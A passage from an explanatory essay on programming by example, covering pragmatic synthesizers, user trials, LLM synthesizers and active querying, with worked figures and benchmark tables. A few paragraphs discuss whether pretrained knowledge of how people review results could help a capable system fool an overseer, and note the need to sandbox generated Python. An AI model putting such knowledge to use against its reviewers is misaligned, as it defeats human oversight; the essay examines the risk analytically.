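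The four regular expressions from the section on teaching proofs are few enough to do this by hand. Suppose the user can give only matching strings. Two expressions match "01", so the literal synthesizer gives `0+1{1}` and `0+1*` a probability of 0.5 each. A user who wants `0+1{1}` can give "01", which leads the literal synthesizer to the right answer with probability 1/2, or "001", which does so with probability 1/3. The informative speaker therefore chooses "01" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. A user who wants `0+1*` can give any of the four strings, including "00", which no other expression matches. The table gives the speaker's probabilities for each expression.

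| String | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

When the pragmatic synthesizer receives "01", it gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.21), or about 0.74, and `0+1*` a probability of about 0.26.

Most of this change would occur even if the user were not trying to help and picked at random among the matching strings. A user who wanted `0+1{1}` would give "01" half the time, because that pattern matches only two of the strings, while a user who wanted `0+1*` would give it a quarter of the time. This difference raises the probability of `0+1{1}` from 0.5 to 0.67. A synthesizer that assumed random choice would also rank the same pattern first as the pragmatic one for all four strings. The literal synthesizer is therefore a weak baseline when users give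 only matching strings, because it ignores information that even a random choice would provide.

### Trials on grid patterns and regular expressions

The 2020 trial did not have this weakness. Participants had to get a robot to reproduce one of 17,976 possible patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Each example showed the correct symbol for one square. Every pattern had exactly 49 correct examples, one per square, so an example chosen at random would not favour any of the patterns that fit it.

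Pu and colleagues recruited 55 people online and kept the data from the 48 who passed a quiz on the instructions. Each person communicated the same ten patterns to two robots, a white one that used the literal synthesizer and a blue one that used the pragmatic synthesizer. The robots displayed a new guess after each symbol. People needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, or roughly five instead of eight, and 77% said it was easier to work with. They reported that the literal robot needed extra pebbles to mark where a pattern stopped, while the pragmatic one could infer the pattern's size from its corners.

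A synthesizer with a hand-written preference might have done nearly as well. When Pu and colleagues replaced the human users with a simulated one, the informative speaker, the pragmatic synthesizer needed 3.34 symbols on average. A synthesizer that ranked patterns by fewest animals, then by fewest kinds of animal, needed 3.8. The comparison somewhat favours the pragmatic synthesizer, because the simulated user exactly matched its model of the user.

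Vaithilingam and colleagues then tested 30 people on 350 regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. When users could give only matching strings, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic synthesizer and 51% with the literal one. With the literal synthesizer, people had to resort to non-matching strings, which they found hard to think of. Matching strings alone were often not enough because they cannot contradict a guess that is too broad, which is Gold's problem of learning from positive examples. The pragmatic synthesizer avoids this problem in practice by ranking broad expressions low. But some of its advantage probably came from the weakness of the literal synthesizer.

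To evaluate one program, the pragmatic synthesizer has to work out what users with other programs in mind would have said, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of programs. For a 2024 trial with 3,500 regular expressions, Pu and colleagues ran this calculation in advance. They had the informative speaker choose examples for each program and recorded how the pragmatic synthesizer ranked the programs that fit. They then put all 3,500 in random order and swapped pairs whose order disagreed with these records until the rate of swapping stabilized. The new synthesizer discards programs inconsistent with the user's examples and returns the highest remaining one on this fixed list.

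Eight people from the researchers' own institution each tried to communicate four expressions, once with the fixed list and once with the literal synthesizer. They succeeded 93.75% of the time with the list (30 of 32 attempts) and 65.63% with the literal synthesizer (21 of 32). The difference is large, but it comes from only eight people.

Pu and colleagues also replayed the examples that people had given in the two earlier trials to each kind of synthesizer. They tried two ways of making a fixed ranking, and the table shows the better one for each task.

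| Examples replayed | Literal | Pragmatic | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, given to the literal robot | 64% | 75% | 78% |
| Grid patterns, given to the pragmatic robot | 15% | 92% | 87% |
| Regular expressions, given to the literal robot | 28% | 88% | 82% |
| Regular expressions, given to the pragmatic robot | 13% | 82% | 68% |

The figures of 15% and 13% make the literal synthesizer look worse than it is. The original sessions ended as soon as the pragmatic robot guessed correctly, so the replay often ran out of examples early. The first and third rows are more informative, and there the pragmatic synthesizer did better even with examples that people had chosen while working with a literal robot.

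The fixed ranking was over a hundred times faster than the full calculation and only slightly less accurate, but its accuracy depended on how it was made. The method that worked best for the regular expressions succeeded in only 50% of the replays in the second row, and the method that worked best for the grids succeeded in only 28% of those in the fourth.

### A user model that turns into a ranking

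In the same paper, Pu and colleagues proved that when the user gives only one example, there is a fixed ranking of programs that, whatever the example is, orders the programs that fit it the same way the pragmatic synthesizer does.

The proof follows from the calculation. The literal synthesizer starts with a table of ones and zeros showing which programs fit which examples, with a row for each example and a column for each program. It divides each row by its total. The informative speaker then divides each column by its total, and the pragmatic synthesizer divides each row again. Every entry in the final table is the original one or zero multiplied by a number for its row and a number for its column. Two programs that fit the same example share a row number, so only their column numbers can differ, and these give the ranking. Further rounds only multiply in more row and column numbers, so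 the result holds for any number of rounds.

For the four regular expressions, the column numbers are 3 for `0{2}1+`, 2 for `0{1}`, 1.2 for `0+1{1}` and about 0.43 for `0+1*`. If the user gives "01", the synthesizer can calculate the probability of `0+1{1}` without simulating the user, as 1.2/(1.2 + 0.43), which is again 0.74. A literal synthesizer with these four numbers as its prior would give the same probabilities as the pragmatic one for every string.

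The theorem no longer applies when the user gives several examples. After the first example, the simulated user chooses the next from a smaller table, which has different column totals. One program can then rank above another after some examples and below it after others, and no single list can match both orders. The fixed list still succeeded in the 2024 trial, so such conflicts did little harm there. Pu and colleagues don't know how to predict the number of conflicts from the table of programs and examples.

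The theorem complicates efforts to keep human models out of a machine. The opening section listed the user's choice of examples and the machine's inductive bias as separate places where information about people could enter. But when the user gives only one example, the inductive bias can include an assumption about how users choose without any explicit model of a user. An engineer who inspected the 2024 synthesizer would find only a list of regular expressions and a routine for discarding some of them. A system can therefore make assumptions about users even if none of its components represents a user.

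A designer who had never thought about helpful users might arrive at almost the same ranking by favouring specific programs. Ordering the four expressions by how few strings they match gives the same order, except that `0{2}1+` and `0{1}` tie for first place. Someone reading the list could not tell which assumption produced it.

Pu and colleagues derived the pragmatic ranking without records of human behaviour, so withholding data about people would not have prevented it. They needed only the programs, the possible examples and the assumption that users try to be informative. A capable system that had the programs and examples could presumably work out the rest.

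A fixed ranking, however, can hold only fairly general assumptions. In the example of the shop with two sale seasons, a teacher and learner who agree to name the first season need only one example. But the four rules are symmetrical, so their column numbers are equal, and after "spring: yes" the pragmatic synthesizer, like the literal one, gives 50% to each of the two rules that fit. A ranking cannot record that a particular example signals a particular program. Many detailed habits of real users are of this kind, and so is most of the knowledge that would help a machine predict which rows a user will check, so a ranking that favours specific programs would barely help the machine deceive a user.

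The informative speaker, however, predicts which examples a user will choose, so a machine that kept it would have a rough guide to the cases that people find revealing. A fixed list discards this guide, which may be a better reason to use such a list than its speed.

### Neural networks trained on simulated users

There are too many realistic regular expressions to list, even in advance. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) replaced the full table with two neural networks, one that proposes examples for a program and one that proposes programs for a set of examples. They first trained both networks on randomly generated examples.

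They then had the first network suggest examples for a target expression and the second suggest other expressions the user might have meant. These suggestions form a table small enough for the RSA calculation, which picks the most informative example. They repeated this to build sets of examples for 1,024 expressions, trained both networks on the results, and started another round. They tested the version that had been through five rounds.

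Eleven people used three synthesizers in 340 sessions, with up to ten examples in each.

| Synthesizer's training | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random examples only | 43.4% |
| Random examples, then examples people wrote for 400 expressions | 58.7% |
| Random examples, then simulated informative examples | 66.1% |

The synthesizer in the top row is a fairer comparison than the literal one in the earlier trials, because it was trained on random examples and so could learn what they reveal. Vaduguru and colleagues say in one place that their method outperformed training on human examples and in another that it matched it. The seven-point gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the results better support the claim that it matched.

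In one session, the user wanted to match a 4 followed by at least two A's, and gave the string "4AAAAAAAAAAAAAAA". The synthesizer trained on random examples returned a pattern for a 4 followed by at least one A. The one trained on informative examples returned the correct pattern, presumably because users who want to allow a single A tend to give an example with only one.

Vaduguru and colleagues say that they used no human data in training, which is true in a narrow sense. They used examples that people had written for 40 expressions to decide which round's network to keep. They also started from a network that others had trained on text, and took their expressions from templates based on questions people ask online. Two networks that train each other can drift into a private code, so checking them against the human examples may have been important. Unlike a ranking, a network that receives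 the examples as input can also learn that a particular example signals a particular program, so its built-in assumptions about users would be much harder to identify by inspection.

Later work applied the same idea to instructions in words. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, had a language model write ten candidate programs for an instruction, then write the instruction that each program would best fit. Their method prefers a candidate if the user's wording supports it more distinctively than those alternative wordings do. It was the most accurate method they compared in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Results for spreadsheets were weaker. *SpreadNaLa* (2024) tested several similar methods on formulas that GPT-3.5 wrote, and even the best often chose a formula that differed from the human-written one.

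### When the user is not teaching

In all the trials with examples, people were given a target and asked to communicate it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot that learns a person's goal from their actions wrongly assumes that the person is teaching it. In their illustration, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but not whether walking on grass is. A person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, but a person who is just trying to get somewhere might use the pavement even if the grass is fine. If a person who isn't teaching takes the pavement, a pragmatic robot, which assumes it is being taught, concludes too confidently that the grass is forbidden.

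Let $H_0$ be a person who simply acts and $H_1$ one who teaches. The literal robot $R_0$ responds as well as possible to $H_0$, and the pragmatic robot $R_1$ responds as well as possible to $H_1$. If $U$ is how well a pair does together, then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because teaching, by definition, helps the literal robot at least as much as simply acting would. The third holds because $R_0$ is the best partner for someone who simply acts. A pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching is therefore the worst of the four pairs. Milli and Dragan conclude that literal robots are more robust.

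To choose which machine to build, a designer also needs to know the sizes of the gaps, which the inequality doesn't give. Suppose the four pairs succeed 95%, 65%, 60% and 55% of the time, in the order of the formula. The pragmatic machine then gains 30 percentage points with a user who teaches and loses 5 with one who doesn't, so it would be the better choice if more than one user in seven taught.

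The data from people are a stronger objection. Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost points, so a robot had to choose among eight possibilities. Some participants were only trying to score well. The others knew that another person would learn from their route and that their bonus would depend on how well that person did. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although that difference could be due to chance.

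One reason is that people differ. The model of a teacher described only 70% of the teaching group better than the model of someone who simply acts. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because in simulations where 30% of the teachers simply acted, the pragmatic robot was still right 90% of the time and still did better than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more.

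A more accurate model of people did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's routes much better, but the robot did no better at working out which tiles were safe. They also give a small example in which the better predictor of behaviour is worse at inferring goals. In a version restated for programs, three users want program A and six want program B. One of the A users and two of the B users give the same ambiguous example. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will give it. If A and B are also treated as equally popular, the machine assigns each a probability of 1/2. A less accurate model predicts that two-thirds of the B users will give it, so the machine assigns B a probability of 2/3. This is correct only because the error about behaviour cancels the error about popularity. The example proves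 that better prediction does not guarantee better inference, but with the correct prior the accurate model would also have reached 2/3.

Three differences might explain why the pragmatic machine won in the trials of synthesizers and lost here. Users of the synthesizers saw a new guess after each example and could correct a misunderstanding, while the people on the grid of tiles got no feedback from the robot. Those people also earned points for their own routes, so even the teachers had an aim besides teaching. Finally, Milli and Dragan's literal robot was a stronger baseline than a synthesizer that chooses at random among the programs that fit, because it had a sensible model of how people act when they are trying to score well.

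A spreadsheet user, like the people on the tiles, has a second aim, since they mainly want the column filled. Suppose they type "G" beside "Gordon Freeman" only because it is the top row. All four programs from the opening section fit, and if they are equally likely beforehand, a literal synthesizer correctly leaves each at a probability of 0.25. With the four names in that section's table as the possible examples, the pragmatic calculation lowers the constant "G" to 0.19 and the first capital letter to 0.23, because a helpful user who wanted either program would probably have picked a more revealing row. That inference has no basis for a user who simply started at the top. The shift is small and further examples can correct it, but if the user did want the first capital letter, the synthesizer would start with the wrong program.

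None of the trials measured how often this happens. They also protected users from its consequences, because a session counted as a success only when the computer confirmed that the guess matched the target. Someone filling in a real column has to notice a wrong program themselves. Milli and Dragan suggest making machines easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of their teachers. For example, a synthesizer could show the user a row for which the remaining programs give different outputs, which requires no theory of why the user typed "G".

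## Trials of neural networks and language models as synthesizers

Engineers wrote Flash Fill's DSL and its first ranking by hand. Researchers have since moved more of this work to neural networks, which learn from practice problems what the engineers had to write down. Language models go furthest, because they need neither a specially designed DSL nor a specially designed ranking. They can write programs in an ordinary language such as Python, and they tend to write plausible programs more often than implausible ones. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) attributes their success at this work to their ability to write code and to knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and code, most of it written by people. So the prior now comes from human writing, even though the user still types only examples.

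### What the early networks learned

In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) trained a network to estimate from lists of numbers which of 34 functions the target program uses. In one example, the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The numbers are all negative, divisible by four and sorted from highest to lowest, which suggests that the program keeps negative numbers, multiplies by four and sorts. An ordinary search then tried the most likely functions first, which made it roughly ten times faster. Balog and colleagues still designed the DSL, the search and the procedure that generated practice programs, and they did not address ranking.

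Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, had a network write the whole program, one symbol at a time, in a hand-made DSL similar to Flash Fill's. Because only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks were available, far too few for training, they trained the network on programs sampled at random from the DSL and run on random strings. They tested it on 205 real tasks, with four examples for each, and counted a task as solved only if the program was correct on all six further rows. The best version solved 92%. When they added typing errors to the examples, it still solved 80%, while a hand-engineered synthesizer solved 6%.

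In both systems, people wrote the DSL. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that extends its own DSL. It solves some tasks, looks for code that recurs in its solutions, and adds that code to its library as new operations. It also trains a network to guide the search, partly on random programs from the library. While working on lists, it learned to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort a list with five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years. On 108 text-editing problems from a competition, the system solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

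Ellis and colleagues still chose DreamCoder's starting operations and training tasks, and the tasks determined what went into its library. When they gave it strings from 256 columns of web data, it learned the formats of phone numbers, dates and sums of money, which are human conventions, without being given any sentences. But the library consists of code, so an engineer can inspect it.

### From a few seed problems to a trained synthesizer

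In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) used Python instead of a domain-specific language. In the simplest version of their method, a language model receives the examples and writes many programs. The computer runs each program, discards those that fail to reproduce the examples, and returns one of the rest at random.

Choosing at random among the programs that fit the user's examples takes the place of a ranking, because it favors the kinds of program the model writes more often. Suppose the model writes 100 programs for the column of names, and 40 of them fit the examples. If 30 of these print "E" for "eli Vance" and 10 print "e", the user gets "E" three times out of four.

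Li and Ellis found that existing models did poorly at this, so they fine-tuned one, meaning that they continued its training on narrower data. No large collection of programs with suitable inputs and outputs existed. For text editing, they started with 40 problems, which they call seeds. They showed ten at a time to a language model and asked it for a new problem with a Python function that solves it. They then ran the function to get the outputs, so these were correct by construction. This produced about 10,000 problems. If $f$ is a program, $X$ its inputs and $Y = f(X)$ its outputs, the training adjusts the model to raise

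$$\log q(f \mid X, Y),$$

where $q(f \mid X, Y)$ is the probability that the model writes $f$ when it sees only the pairs.

Their hardest test of text editing used problems from Microsoft's PROSE team. Excel's Flash Fill got every held-out row right on 33% of the problems, while the fine-tuned model, which has 33 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did so on 82%. The model wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, so for 6% it had a correct program but returned a different one that also fitted the examples. FlashFill++ writes at least one correct program for nearly 100%, but this is an easier measure, and its designers have published no figure for how often it gets every held-out row right.

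Li and Ellis gave the model ten examples whenever a problem had enough, so the 82% does not measure how well it would work for someone who types one or two. Some problems had only one row left for the test. The model also needed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, which took a few minutes on a powerful graphics card. Gulwani's 2011 prototype usually took less than a tenth of a second.

Li and Ellis also found that the examples guide what the model writes, rather than the model merely guessing common programs until one fits. If it were guessing, problems would be easy when their solutions were likely under the generator that produced the training data. But that likelihood predicted difficulty poorly, as did the length of the program. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the solution after seeing the examples.

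The choice of seeds strongly affected the results. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters solved 76% of the text problems when its seeds came from other PROSE problems, but 59% when they came from an easier competition set. To narrow this gap, Li and Ellis ran the model on the new kind of problem, added its successful programs to the seeds, generated fresh training data and trained it again. This raised the success rate by around ten percentage points in each of their three kinds of task. The gain for text is probably somewhat overstated, because they used all the test rows to decide which programs had succeeded.

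They designed this last step for users with unusual tasks who can judge whether a program works but cannot write one. In a product, a program would count as successful if the user accepted its output, so programs with errors that users overlook could become seeds. Tuning Flash Fill's ranking to increase acceptances would carry the same risk, but this model already contains far more information about people.

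### How newer models do without fine-tuning

The poor results for untuned models date from 2024, and newer models do much better. *PBEBench* (2025) tests them on sequences of text replacements whose order matters. Replacing "a" with "b" and then "b" with "c" turns "ab" into "cc", while the opposite order gives "bc". The shorter tasks need two to five replacements and the longer ones up to twenty. The table shows the results that *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports for models without special training on such tasks.

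| Model and method | Shorter tasks solved | Longer tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one try | 62.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5, one try | 72.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3.6 agent, up to 100 steps of writing and testing code | 87.2% | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of 32 tries | 93.8% | 68.4% |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, so the best current models may well do better. But these scores measure something easier than Li and Ellis's 82%, because a task counts as solved when the program reproduces all the given examples, with no test on new inputs. The successful programs from gpt-oss-120b were also more complex than the target programs on average, especially for the longer tasks, and some probably give different outputs from the targets on new strings. The table therefore shows that language models have become good at finding a program consistent with the examples, but it is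 weaker evidence of whether they choose the one the user wants.

Chan and Cotterell looked at that choice more directly, in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped each model's programs by behaviour and checked how often the most probable group contained the target program. For every model, this happened far less often than the group's probability implied, so the models were overconfident. A synthesizer that relies on an overconfident prior will settle on a wrong program too early. Chan and Cotterell add that their targets, Python functions from programming problems, may differ from the programs people would find plausible, and that the prior might be better calibrated for those.

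Another version of the problems omitted the functions' names, since a name like "remove_duplicates" would give the model a hint in words. Words in the examples themselves are harder to remove.

### "NY" and "New York"

One of Li and Ellis's problems pairs "NY" with "New York", "CA" with "California" and "AK" with "Alaska". The model wrote a program with a table of American states, including "AL" for "Alabama". That pair was not among the examples, and no rule about letters could derive it from them. The model had learned the abbreviations from human writing, and the three examples were enough to prompt it to use that knowledge.

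The user gave no instruction, but the three pairs specified the same task as the phrase "write out the state names". This worked only because the strings are themselves pieces of language. If a company's private codes paired "QX" with "Fendale" and "RT" with "Morwick", no synthesizer could fill in the next row without the company's list. Flash Fill's extended version could also look up values, but only in tables that someone had supplied.

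Lists of numbers give a model much less to recognise, because a pair such as [3, 1, 3] and [3, 1] refers to nothing outside itself. Programmers' habits still matter, since they often want to remove duplicates and rarely want to delete every third item that follows a prime. Li and Ellis's model solved all ten problems they tried from an older list benchmark, including removing duplicates and reversing a list, but they note that many of these were plausibly in its pretraining data.

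Li and Ellis tested a model on drawings, which are even further removed from words. They divided each picture into a 32-by-32 grid and replaced each square with a digit for its darkness. The model had to write a program that moves a simulated pen to reproduce the picture. It succeeded on 90% of the test drawings, outperforming two earlier systems that also received an English description of how to draw each picture. A model can evidently do tasks like this without a verbal description, but the result depends on familiar material. When Li and Ellis gave the model a hand-drawn figure instead of a clean computer graphic, most of its programs did not reproduce it.

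### Sound laws from pairs of words

In historical linguistics, the examples are words, but the rule concerns their sounds rather than their meanings. A language's sounds tend to change over time in regular ways, which linguists call sound laws. One law in the history of Huishu, a Tangkhulic language, adds a "k" to words that end in "i" or "u". A linguist can treat the older forms of many words as inputs and the newer forms as outputs, then look for the program that turns one into the other.

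In *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used this task to test how closely training problems should resemble real ones. They fine-tuned each copy of a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 artificial problems, then tested it on 85 sound laws from the histories of Huishu and four Polynesian languages. Where the table gives two figures, the training words came from Proto-Tangkhulic and Proto-Oceanic, two reconstructed ancestral languages.

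| Sound laws used in training | Words used in training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random strings of sounds | 52.8% |
| Written by a language model | Invented, pronounceable words | 59.1% |
| Written by a language model | Words from an ancestral language | 54.5% and 58.4% |
| Real laws from a database | Words from an ancestral language | 39.1% and 50.5% |

Naik, Agrawal and colleagues had expected the most realistic training to work best. Word-like inputs helped, but real sound laws made the results worse. The researchers suggest that random laws keep a model from picking up harmful biases from a set of real laws that are too similar. The small differences in the table mean little, because the average gives the five laws from Niue as much weight as the 43 from Huishu. The result for real laws is more convincing, although it comes largely from Huishu. With Proto-Oceanic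 words, training on real laws did as well as any other method for Hawaiian, Samoan and Tongan.

Completely random problems came within about six percentage points of the best result, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use less human data. But every copy started from the same model, already trained on text and code written by people, so this does not show that a synthesizer can work without any human data.

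### A prior that engineers cannot read

With a language model as the synthesizer, the user's examples still contain no instructions. Li and Ellis's prompt includes an English sentence asking for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs, but the researchers wrote it and used it unchanged for every text-editing task. The prior is now in the model's 33 billion parameters, which nobody can read as an engineer can read Flash Fill's DSL and ranking. Li and Ellis acknowledge that one can often say exactly why a classic synthesizer did or didn't solve a problem, and that this is much harder with a neural network.

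Anyone who reads Python can still check the program's table of states line by line, and the computer can run the program without the language model. However, Python lacks a DSL's limits on what a program can do. A Flash Fill program can only rearrange text, while a Python program could delete files or send data over a network. Someone therefore has to run the model's programs in a restricted environment or check them first.

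Pretraining covers facts that would not help a machine fool an overseer, such as the names of the states, but it also covers how people review spreadsheets, which errors they tend to miss and what makes a result look trustworthy. There is no simple way to keep the first kind of knowledge and remove the second. Li and Ellis trained their model to reproduce working programs, not to win approval, so it had no incentive to use such knowledge, and their results give no reason to think that it did. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits would apply in full to a much more capable system.

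### Whether synthetic training would avoid the problem

Synthetic training data passes on human knowledge when a language model writes it from human seeds and prompts, as happened with Li and Ellis's 10,000 text-editing problems. The 40 seeds came from a benchmark of tasks that Microsoft had collected. A language model trained on human text wrote the new problems in response to English prompts. The prompt for text editing described a new feature in Excel, and the one for number lists described the model as a computer science professor writing puzzles for students. The model that learned from these problems had also been pretrained.

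Devlin and colleagues came much closer to doing without information about people. Their network learned only from random programs and random characters, yet it solved 92% of real spreadsheet tasks. The remaining information about people was mostly in the DSL, which anyone can read and which has operations for words, numbers and capitalised text. But random programs and strings do not reflect what people do with names. The network could learn that two programs both fit "G" and "A", but its training gave it little reason to expect that a user would want "E" for "eli Vance". This was less of a problem with four examples per task than it would be with one. The network also could not have completed the list of states, because its training contained no geography.

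*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a more recent learner trained in a similar way. The procedure samples a program from a chosen distribution, generates suitable inputs for it, and trains the network to predict the program's output for a new input without giving it the program's code. The designers still have to choose the distribution, and that choice is a prior, as Li and Ellis's seeds were. The prior can be very weak if the designers give up tasks that depend on human conventions.

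A language model can also be used to write the synthesizer. Naik, Mathur and colleagues gave AI coding agents about 100 records of a language model's attempts at the text-replacement tasks, and had the agents write ordinary programs that solve such tasks without calling a language model. Seven of these solvers together solved 84.7% of the longer tasks, compared with 68.4% for gpt-oss-120b with 32 tries, and building all seven cost about seven dollars. Most of the solvers also worked unmodified on real sound changes, where together they reached 80.1%.

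The agents had learned from human text, so their solvers could contain assumptions from it. But each solver is a single Python file with a written description of its method, and an engineer can read both. The solvers also search only within a DSL of short text replacements that the benchmark's designers fixed in advance. They are therefore far easier to audit than a language model, but they cannot work out that "AL" stands for "Alabama".

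## Trials in which the machine chooses the inputs

A user who gives an example chooses both the input and the output, and a pragmatic synthesizer draws conclusions from both choices. If the machine picks the input and the user supplies only the output, the machine can learn nothing about the user from the choice of input. This design helps to test the suspicion from earlier sections that removing information about people from one part of a system only moves it to another.

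### Two kinds of question

Dana Angluin set out the standard theory of learners that choose their own inputs in 1987. Her learner can use a membership query to find out whether a string it picks is in the language. It can also propose a complete rule in an equivalence query, and the teacher either accepts the rule or gives a counterexample. With both kinds of query, a learner can identify any regular language exactly and efficiently, although Gold had proved that no learner can identify all of them from positive examples alone.

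Only membership queries give the user no choice of input. A user who scans a filled column and corrects a wrong row is answering an equivalence query, and which error they correct may show what they care about.

Users may have to give many more answers when the machine chooses the inputs. In the earlier 500-row spreadsheet, a user who knows which row is the duplicate can flag it and finish, but a machine that must pick the rows itself learns almost nothing from each "no" and may need hundreds of answers to find it.

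### Questions about the user's own data

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) tested this kind of questioning with people, in response to complaints about Flash Fill and related tools. The Excel author John Walkenbach had warned that Flash Fill could produce bad data and that users might miss the exceptions unless they examined the results very carefully. After Microsoft made a related data-extraction tool display its program, one expert user commented, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

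Mayer and colleagues built two interfaces. One paraphrased the synthesizer's program in English and let users replace parts of it with alternatives that also fitted their examples. The other ran the consistent programs on the user's own data and, where their outputs differed, had the user choose the correct one. Participants extracting structured data from untidy text files made significantly fewer errors with either interface and took no longer to finish.

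Participants slightly preferred the questions, although earlier complaints had suggested that users wanted to see the program. Mayer and colleagues think this is because the questions alert the user to a problem, while the paraphrased program helps only a user who has already noticed a mistake. The user also answers the questions with an output, which keeps words out of the specification.

### Which question to ask

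With many possible questions, the machine needs a way to choose. Chan and Cotterell choose the input whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the target program the most. Each program gives one output per input, so the expected gain from asking about an input $x$ depends only on how evenly the candidates' probability is spread over the possible answers $y$:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

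The table applies this formula to the four candidate programs from the opening section and their invented prior. The probability of each answer is in brackets.

| Name | Predicted answers | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Freeman | G (1.0) | 0 bits |
| Alyx Vance | A (0.9), G (0.1) | 0.47 bits |
| eli Vance | e (0.7), V (0.2), G (0.1) | 1.16 bits |
| 't Hooft | t (0.4), ' (0.3), H (0.2), G (0.1) | 1.85 bits |

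The machine therefore presents "'t Hooft", the row that a user working from the top might never have considered. If the user types "H", only the program that returns the first capital letter remains. If they type "T", all four programs are wrong and the machine has to look for others.

In the full algorithm, a language model supplies the prior. It writes 64 programs that should fit the initial examples, and the algorithm groups them by their outputs on 64 test inputs. After each answer from the user, the algorithm discards the programs that gave a different output. If too few remain, the model writes more with the user's answers in its prompt. The algorithm stops when one group holds more than half of the probability, and returns a program from that group.

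### How many questions the algorithm needs

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the target's group starts with probability $p$, which is at most ½, and every answer is certain to carry at least $\gamma$ bits. This means that no answer the machine might receive has a probability above $2^{-\gamma}$. The number of questions $T$ then satisfies

$$T \leq \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

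This follows because each answer removes every program that predicted something else, which divides the target's probability by the probability of that answer. The target's probability therefore grows by a factor of at least $2^{\gamma}$ each time, which can happen only a limited number of times before it passes one half.

If the target's probability is one in a million and every answer carries at least one bit, 19 questions are enough, because $\log_2 500{,}000$ is about 18.9. The earlier bound for random examples was 337 for a million equally probable programs. The machine still needs about 337 inputs on which to compare the programs, but the user has to supply outputs for only 19 of them. If answers carry as little as half a bit, the limit rises to 38. The limit is useless for the duplicate rows, because the answer is nearly always "no" and $\gamma$ is close to zero.

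The theorem limits how long the algorithm runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm returns the right program. Chan and Cotterell show that it returns a wrong group exactly when a group with a higher prior probability than the target's fits all the answers, since answers never reorder the programs that remain.

### A benchmark of hidden functions

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 1,114 Python functions. A language model sees ten input-output pairs for a hidden function and has to write a function that behaves the same way. It can choose more inputs and see their outputs, up to a total of 30 pairs. It can also submit two attempts to a testing tool, which searches for an input on which the attempt and the hidden function differ.

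The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions. All 18 date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better. When o3-mini could also see each function's real name, which was only a word or two, it succeeded on 59.5%.

The benchmark also shows that ten examples often fail to identify the intended program. Of o3-mini's first attempts, 67.6% reproduced all ten pairs, but only 38.9% passed the testing tool. More than a quarter of its first attempts were therefore consistent with the examples but wrong. Letting the model choose up to 20 more inputs raised its success rate only slightly, from 51.3% with the first ten pairs alone to 56.1%.

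### What better questions achieved

Chan and Cotterell compared their algorithm with the benchmark's method, in which the language model acts as an agent that picks inputs and decides when to stop. They used six open models and hid the functions' names. The table shows the percentage of functions each method got right when starting from one or ten examples.

| Model | Agent, from 1 | Algorithm, from 1 | Agent, from 10 | Algorithm, from 10 |
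|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Accuracy rose most for Olmo 3, by 22 percentage points when it started from ten examples. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest reduction in examples used, 10.5 when it started from one. Ministral's accuracy fell in both settings. When starting from ten examples, Ministral and Qwen2.5 32B also used slightly more examples with the algorithm than without it.

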